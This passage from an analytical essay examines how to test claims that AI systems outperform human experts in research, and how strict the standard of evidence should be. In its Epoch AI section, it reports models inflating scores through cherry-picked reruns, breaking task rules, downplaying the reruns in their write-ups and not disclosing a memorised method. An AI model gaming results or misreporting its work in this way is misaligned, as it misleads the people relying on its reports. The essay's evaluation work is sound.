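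The design favors the experts in one respect, because it compares the model's average over six runs per task with the best human attempt, which may have been partly lucky. The ratio does not reflect any improvement beyond the best expert's final score, so Jaffe and Sherburn measured the newest models indirectly, by comparing them with an earlier one, Opus 5.0, and converting the results into human units. As with chess ratings, this assumes that an advantage over another machine carries over to people. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, but scoring everyone on the other seven hardly changed its multiplier.

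### How far the best of three may be from the best in the field

Twenty-four experts on eight tasks is an average of three per task. By the best-of-*n* calculation, the best of three randomly chosen experts would be about 2.35 standard deviations below the best of a thousand.

How much this matters depends on how much computing time a researcher's skill saves. Suppose each additional standard deviation of skill multiplies a researcher's efficiency by the same factor.

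| Efficiency factor per standard deviation | Best of 1,000 compared with best of 3 | Opus 5.5 compared with best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.5 times as efficient | 1.5 times as efficient |
| 1.5 | 2.6 times | 0.9 times |
| 2 | 5.1 times | 0.45 times |

The break-even factor is about 1.43. A factor of 1.5 would mean that someone one standard deviation above average needs two thirds of the computing time, which is a plausible difference between researchers. The experts were probably better than a random sample, which would narrow the gap, but nobody had ranked them against others in their field. TasteVal therefore supports the claim that, on problems like these, Opus 5.5 designs experiments more efficiently than the best of about three qualified people. It can't show whether the model is better than the best researchers.

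Such measurements can matter a great deal. When Jaffe and Sherburn put TasteVal's rate of improvement into a forecasting model built by the AI 2027 team, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation rather than a forecast.

### Coding tests and programming contests

METR uses people mainly to measure how hard its tasks are. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It also reports that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. This direct comparison is the evidence for a superhuman claim, rather than the 27-hour horizon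 alone, because a model fails half the tasks at its horizon.

The horizon also depends on who the people were, because METR's original analysis defined a task's length as the average time of the people who completed it. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error as large as the spread between individuals would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could become anything from 12 to 62. The rate of improvement is much more secure, since the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. That rate might still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

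A late 2026 study compared AI systems with one expert solution on each of 100 scientific coding tasks. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* reports that each system started from a working program, had up to 12 hours to improve it, and was then scored on hidden test cases. Opus 5.5 beat the expert solution on 86 tasks, by more than five points on 72 of them. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol beat it on 81. Each system attempted each task only once, so the five-task difference could easily be due to chance.

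The lead over the expert solutions is too large for that explanation, but one expert per task is the weakest human comparison a study can use. If Opus 5.5 had an 86% chance of beating any randomly chosen expert on each task, it would beat the best of three experts on about 64% of tasks and the best of ten on about 22%.

Programming contests have much stronger human entrants, because people qualify for the finals by beating thousands of others. In July 2025, OpenAI entered a model in a ten-hour AtCoder final in Tokyo, where it came second to the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak. The final had only one problem, so the order could well have been different on another day. Two months later, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems from the world finals of the ICPC, the main university contest, within the five-hour limit. The best student team solved 11. The objection about weak comparators applies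 less to these results than to TasteVal, but contest problems take hours, come fully specified and are scored automatically.

### Epoch AI's test with an unseen method

In October 2026 Epoch AI published a test of whether models could invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently found. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each, 75 times TasteVal's allowance. The models had to beat an existing baseline without internet access and without having seen the human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own previous mistakes.

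Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Sol's achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it also slowed training. When Epoch AI compared results after similar amounts of time and excluded gains made by breaking the task's rules, the figure fell to 15%. Sol seems to have achieved that 15% by copying older methods.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best scores. By the best-of-*n* calculation, the best of ten runs of a useless method will score about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true average. Fable 5 described some reruns in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up.

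Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, probably had the human-written paper in their training data. Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the paper's method from memory, though its output did not mention this. Fable 5.1 tried to build the method but abandoned it after several bad results. Neither matched the original, so coming up with the idea was not the only obstacle.

Epoch AI compared these models with a single published paper, chosen because its method worked, much as First Proof chose mathematical problems that people had already solved. Other researchers presumably tried to improve training at around the same time and found nothing as good. A typical researcher with 3,000 GPU-hours might also have failed, but nobody tested that. The models fell well short of a good recent discovery, which is strong evidence against calling them better than the best researchers but much weaker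 evidence about how they compare with ordinary ones.

### Two papers that the original authors rejected

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of an agent on whole research projects. The test used the central questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, a separate computing budget and full web access to answer each question and write a paper. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers would.

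The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors gave the two papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents proposed directions close to those in the human papers, then abandoned them after tests on small or artificial datasets. They dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, spent less than half their model budget and presented inconclusive negative results as findings. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw nearly all the same failures.

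The graders may have been biased, because they knew that an AI had written the papers and they had spent months on their own answers. But the agents had also sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which had no attachment to the original papers. Those reviewers raised many of the same problems and never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds of review. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

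Bias is therefore unlikely to explain the rejections, but the human and AI projects had very different amounts of time. A team of leading researchers might also produce a poor paper in six days. To find out, organisers could give such a team the same questions, deadline and budget as the AI. They would need many more than two questions, and specialists to grade the papers without knowing who wrote them.

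Anonymous peer review at conferences avoids the bias but has other problems. Two NeurIPS committees that reviewed the same papers disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Developers can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the acceptances. Without the number of submissions, it is hard to calculate a success rate, as is also the case for AI in mathematics. AI Scientist-v2, a project that did report its failures, submitted three papers to a workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold.

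### Why scored tasks and open-ended work disagree

Newer models can't fully explain the better results on scored tasks. Opus 4.8, whose papers the authors rejected, had a TasteVal multiplier of 0.84 (interval 0.45 to 1.78), which put it roughly level with the best of about three experts. Fable 5, which found no improvement in Epoch AI's test, ranked first among 18 models in Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, where the aim is to train a small language model faster. By August 2026 it had closed 82% of the gap to the human record.

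A reliable score reduces how much judgement a researcher needs. Suppose a system has 20 ideas, each with a 10% chance of working. If it can test them all and use a score to identify the good ones, it has an 88% chance of finding at least one. If it has to commit to one idea and can't tell which are good, its chance is 10%. A system with poor judgement can therefore do very well on a scored task by testing many ideas. In open-ended research, someone has to decide what to measure before any score exists, and a bad decision at that stage makes the later work worthless.

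Jaffe and Sherburn tested part of this explanation by hiding the scoring method in four of their tasks. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with only four tasks the drop could be chance. The experts had worked with the scores visible, so the lower figure understates how well the model would compare with them under the same conditions. The models also handled noisy results worse than the strongest experts did. Those experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs and ignored any improvement smaller than that variation, whereas Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

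TasteVal also gave little opportunity for invention. An AI labelled 540 of the models' official submissions and found no components that were new to the literature, in either these or the experts' submissions. With forty hours on one chip, both models and experts may do best by combining known methods well. A lead on such tasks doesn't show who would invent better new methods.

Reports from inside the companies show a similar gap between tests and daily work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running trained models). The divide is evidently not just between coding and research. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that at an 80% success rate, time horizons projected from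 benchmarks are 33 times as long as those OpenAI sees in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. The projection may account for some of that difference, because it infers each model's horizon from a general index of capability.

Models are also improving at open-ended work, though from a lower level. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, but its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Still, METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Forecasters can therefore extrapolate a trend for scored tasks but not yet for open-ended work, which a superhuman AI researcher would also have to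 do.

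## How strict the standard should be

A hospital needs stronger evidence than a magazine does before accepting that a program is the world's best diagnostician. If the claim is wrong, the magazine can print a correction, but a hospital that dismissed its specialists because of it may harm patients before anyone notices the mistake.

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that no evidence ever proves a scientific hypothesis completely, so anyone who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. For example, people should demand more confidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

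### Describing, replacing and taking precautions

Someone who only wants to describe what a system can do may be able to avoid Rudner's decision by reporting the result and its uncertainty. Rudner had heard this suggestion and replied that anyone who states a probability has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is right. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey later renewed the objection, arguing that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses, not accept or reject them. Henschen (2021) argues in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* that Rudner's defenders have failed to refute Jeffrey. Jeffrey's advice works fairly well for superhuman claims, because readers who know the score, the comparator and the margin of error can decide whether that is enough for their purpose. They can't decide this from the word "superhuman" alone.

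People also use descriptions to make decisions. Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues (2025), in *Rigor in AI*, borrow from social science the principle that judging a measurement includes considering the consequences of using it. OpenAI published GPT-5.2's score against professionals alongside its speed and cost, so it could expect some employers to use the score in staffing decisions.

Replacing experts requires much stronger evidence, because people will rely on the system. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) applies a version of this principle to advertising. Under its policy statement, the FTC (1984) expects companies to have a reasonable basis for a claim before they publish it. The amount of evidence needed depends on factors including the consequences of a false claim, the benefits of a true one and the cost of getting the evidence.

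The FTC alleged that DoNotPay, a company that sold a "robot lawyer", had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer and had not hired lawyers to check its work. DoNotPay neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order* of January 2025 required the company to pay $193,000 and barred it from claiming that a product performs like a professional without evidence that meets the standards of the relevant field. A claim to beat the best professionals should need at least as much support as the order requires for a claim to equal an ordinary one.

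When a developer is deciding on safety precautions, wrongly denying that a model has a capability can be worse than wrongly claiming that it does. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against theft and against misuse for weapons of mass destruction, although it had "not yet determined" that the model needed them. Anthropic could not rule out the need because the model had clearly outperformed its predecessor on important tests. In 2026 OpenAI likewise said that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) later confirmed that GPT-6 Astra had reached that level, which means it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Neither company's threshold requires a model to beat the best experts, but the same reasoning would apply if it did.

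The same flaw in a test can be dangerous for one use and fairly harmless for another. If the human participants are rushed or badly paid, their score will be too low. An employer might then replace good staff, while a developer would only take unnecessary precautions. If the testers fail to get the model's best performance, the employer only keeps staff it could have replaced, but the developer might release a dangerous system without safeguards.

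### The decision rule

Let *p* be the probability that a claim is true, *A* the cost of acting on it if it is false, and *B* the cost of not acting on it if it is true. Acting then costs (1 − *p*)*A* on average and not acting costs *pB*, so it is better to act when

$$(1-p)A < pB, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{A}{A+B}$$

Medical researchers proposed the same rule for deciding when to treat someone who may not have the disease, although doctors have not used it widely. In the version given in *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018), *A* is the harm of treating a healthy patient and *B* is the benefit of treating a sick one. If the benefit is nine times the harm, the doctor should treat whenever the chance of disease is above 10%.

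Suppose the evidence gives a 60% chance that a system finds software flaws better than the best human testers. A bank is considering replacing its testers with the system, and the developer is considering restricting access to it. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Bank replaces its testers | Developer restricts access |
|---|---|---|
| *A*, cost of acting if the claim is false | $9 million in extra security breaches | $1 million in lost sales |
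| *B*, cost of not acting if the claim is true | $1 million in unnecessary salaries | $19 million in damage by attackers |
| Threshold, *A*/(*A* + *B*) | 90% | 5% |
| Decision at 60% | Keep the testers | Restrict access |

The bank should keep its testers even though the claim is probably true. The developer should restrict access, and should do so even if the claim had only a 10% chance of being true. It should release the system without restrictions only if it is at least 95% sure that the claim is false.

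None of the tests in the earlier cases produces *p* directly. A p-value is not the probability that a claim is true, so someone has to estimate that probability from all the evidence. A rough estimate is often enough, since the developer's decision is the same for any probability above 5%. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against counting the same outcome in both the probability and the costs. A committee would make a similar mistake if it lowered its estimate of *p* because an error would do terrible harm, then counted that harm again in *A*.

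How strict the standard should be also depends on whose costs count. If customers would bear $8 million of the $9 million in losses, a bank that considered only its own money would use a threshold of 50% and dismiss its testers. That is a good reason not to leave such decisions entirely to the organisation that would save the money.

The rule also helps decide whether more testing is worthwhile. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, advise doctors to order a test only when the probability of disease lies between two thresholds, because only then could the result change the treatment. A test that could lower the developer's estimate from 60% to 20%, but no further, would not change its decision. For the bank, keeping the testers has an expected cost of 0.6 × $1 million, so even a perfect test would be worth no more than $600,000. *The science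 and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) says evaluators should also compare a test's burden with that of other tests that are at least as effective.

### Who should run the test

Whoever chooses the tasks and comparators can often determine the result. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) applied several families of definitions of artificial general intelligence to the claim that current systems qualify because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only the definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, so others might reach different verdicts. The paper also proposes asking who wrote a standard, who profits from it, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can verify it and who may revise it. A company's financial interest is a good reason for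 others to check its standard before relying on it, though that interest doesn't make the standard wrong.

A company selling a replacement for lawyers wants a high score, while one hoping to avoid safety restrictions may want a low one. In both cases an independent organisation should choose the tasks, recruit the experts and grade the answers, much as CASP's assessors do for protein structures. The developer should advise on how to run the system, because outsiders may not know how to get its best performance, but should not be able to block publication of a bad result.

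The testers should also register their analysis in advance, publicly or with a trusted third party. They would state the tasks, the comparator, the main measure, the number of items and the result that would refute the claim. Otherwise they can choose a favourable analysis after seeing the data. Kim and Sandholm did this with the Pluribus poker hands to show the danger.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to state what evidence would have changed their conclusion and whether they registered this in advance. In its model answer, a fictional company tells British and American government institutes beforehand that it will raise a system's risk level if at least three of five conditions hold. One condition is that the system scores above the average human expert on two or more benchmarks. The company may still change its interpretation later, but it has to say so. Independent testers are still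 needed, because registration can't fix a weak comparator chosen at the start.

### What STREAM and CONSORT-AI ask about people

STREAM covers benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities, while CONSORT-AI covers randomised trials of medical AI. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) presents CONSORT-AI, which adds 14 items to CONSORT, the standard checklist for reporting trials. The people in a STREAM report are mostly experts whose score serves as the comparison, whereas those in a clinical trial are patients and the clinicians who treat them.

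| | STREAM | CONSORT-AI, including the CONSORT checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Number, qualifications and recruitment of the experts | Which patients were eligible, and how many were in each group |
| Skill | Field of expertise, and education or experience | Expertise that the system's users needed, and any training |
| Conditions | Time allowed and time spent, tools, pay or other incentives | How the system fitted into care and affected decisions |
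| Results | Human scores with margins of error, and any differences between the human and AI tests | Outcomes in each group with margins of error, and any analysis of the system's errors |
| No human baseline | Reasons for leaving it out, and another basis for comparison | Not applicable, because a randomised trial has a control group |

CONSORT-AI's added items do not cover how the clinicians in a trial rank among their peers, which matters for a claim of superhuman performance. According to ECRIN's *CONSORT 2025 statement* (2025), the latest version of the main checklist has a new item on the eligibility of sites and care providers. This helps, but a clinician can be eligible for a trial without being among the best.

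STREAM assesses only how well developers report a test, so a thorough report of a poor test can still get full marks. If details of the test could help someone make a weapon, STREAM recommends that the developer show them to an independent body and publish that body's statement.

Checklists also work only if people use them. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* examined 65 trials published after the CONSORT-AI checklist. The median trial met 90% of the requirements, but reports often left out the version of the algorithm or a reference to the study protocol. Readers need the version to know which system the result applies to, and the protocol to check whether the researchers changed their analysis. Only three of the 52 journals that published the trials endorsed or required CONSORT-AI.

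### The complaint that critics keep raising the bar

Developers sometimes object that whenever a system passes a test, critics call the test too easy and demand a harder one. This is partly true. Aguilera Briones recalls that when researchers claimed in 2023 to see "sparks" of general intelligence in a new model, people largely agreed on what the model had done but not on whether it counted as general intelligence.

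Some changes to a test are justified, though. Microsoft's translation test had a real fault, which researchers found by showing raters whole articles instead of single sentences. One way to judge an objection is to ask whether critics would also have raised it if the system had failed. If not, they should accept a pass as evidence for the system.

The best remedy is for developers and critics to agree in advance on the test and on what result would settle the claim. Critics could still propose a harder test afterwards, but it would test a broader claim, and they would have to accept the original claim if the system had passed. The agreement would also stop developers from weakening the standard after a disappointing result. It should specify how testers will select new tasks rather than the tasks themselves, because developers could train a system on a published list.

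### The cost of waiting

A second objection is that strict standards delay benefits. If a system diagnoses better than doctors, patients will suffer while researchers spend years proving it. The decision rule includes this harm in *B*, and sometimes the harm should outweigh the benefits of a strict standard.

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2017), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated how strict drug trials should be, given the harm done by approving useless drugs and by rejecting good ones. The usual standard allows a 2.5% chance that a useless drug will pass. They found this too strict for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and for which they assumed no existing therapy. The best figure there was between 23.9% and 27.8%. The usual standard was too lenient for prostate cancer, which is less deadly and for which the best figure was between 1.2% and 1.5%.

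Developers can often avoid much of the delay by making a narrower claim. The Swedish breast-screening trial gave good grounds for having one radiologist instead of two read most mammograms, although it didn't show that AI was better than radiologists. The proposal in *JAMA* to let AI work alone is much broader, so it needs a trial in which AI works alone.

Organisations can also introduce a system in stages. Suppose the bank first lets the system work alone on minor internal software only, where relying on it would cost $50,000 if the claim is false and save $50,000 if it is true. The threshold is then 50%, so the bank can go ahead with 60% confidence in the claim and use the results to decide about the rest of its software.

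A release stage provides evidence only if someone measures the results and can stop the next stage. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave the model to a limited set of organisations and planned to offer it to paying customers "in the coming days". A few days may be enough to find an obvious fault, but not to learn whether the model can replace experts. OpenAI also planned to keep the most powerful cyber capabilities restricted to a small group of trusted testers, which limits the harm even if the first stage reveals little.

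### When to test again

Developers should retest a claim when they change the model, its instructions or its tools in ways that could affect the result. Liu and colleagues warn that even small software changes can seriously affect safety, and recommend monitoring systems after release. Users also find ways to get more out of a model after release. *STREAM (ChemBio)* therefore asks developers to predict how a model's performance might improve over the next three to six months, and also over the next 12 to 24 months if anyone will be able to download it. Such an improvement may require a new test of a claim that a system lacks a dangerous capability, even if the model itself hasn't changed.

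A change of users can also invalidate a result. A medical chatbot that works well when doctors describe the symptoms needs another test before patients use it by themselves. In Go, KataGo's record against ordinary opponents no longer reliably predicted its performance once people had learned the ring attack.

The experts change too. The superforecasters' predictions from 2024 can't show how an AI system compares with forecasters who now use AI in their research. Experts could also get worse if they rely on AI and lose practice, and then a system could overtake them without improving. To detect this, testers should keep some of the original tasks private and have each new group of experts do them with and without AI.
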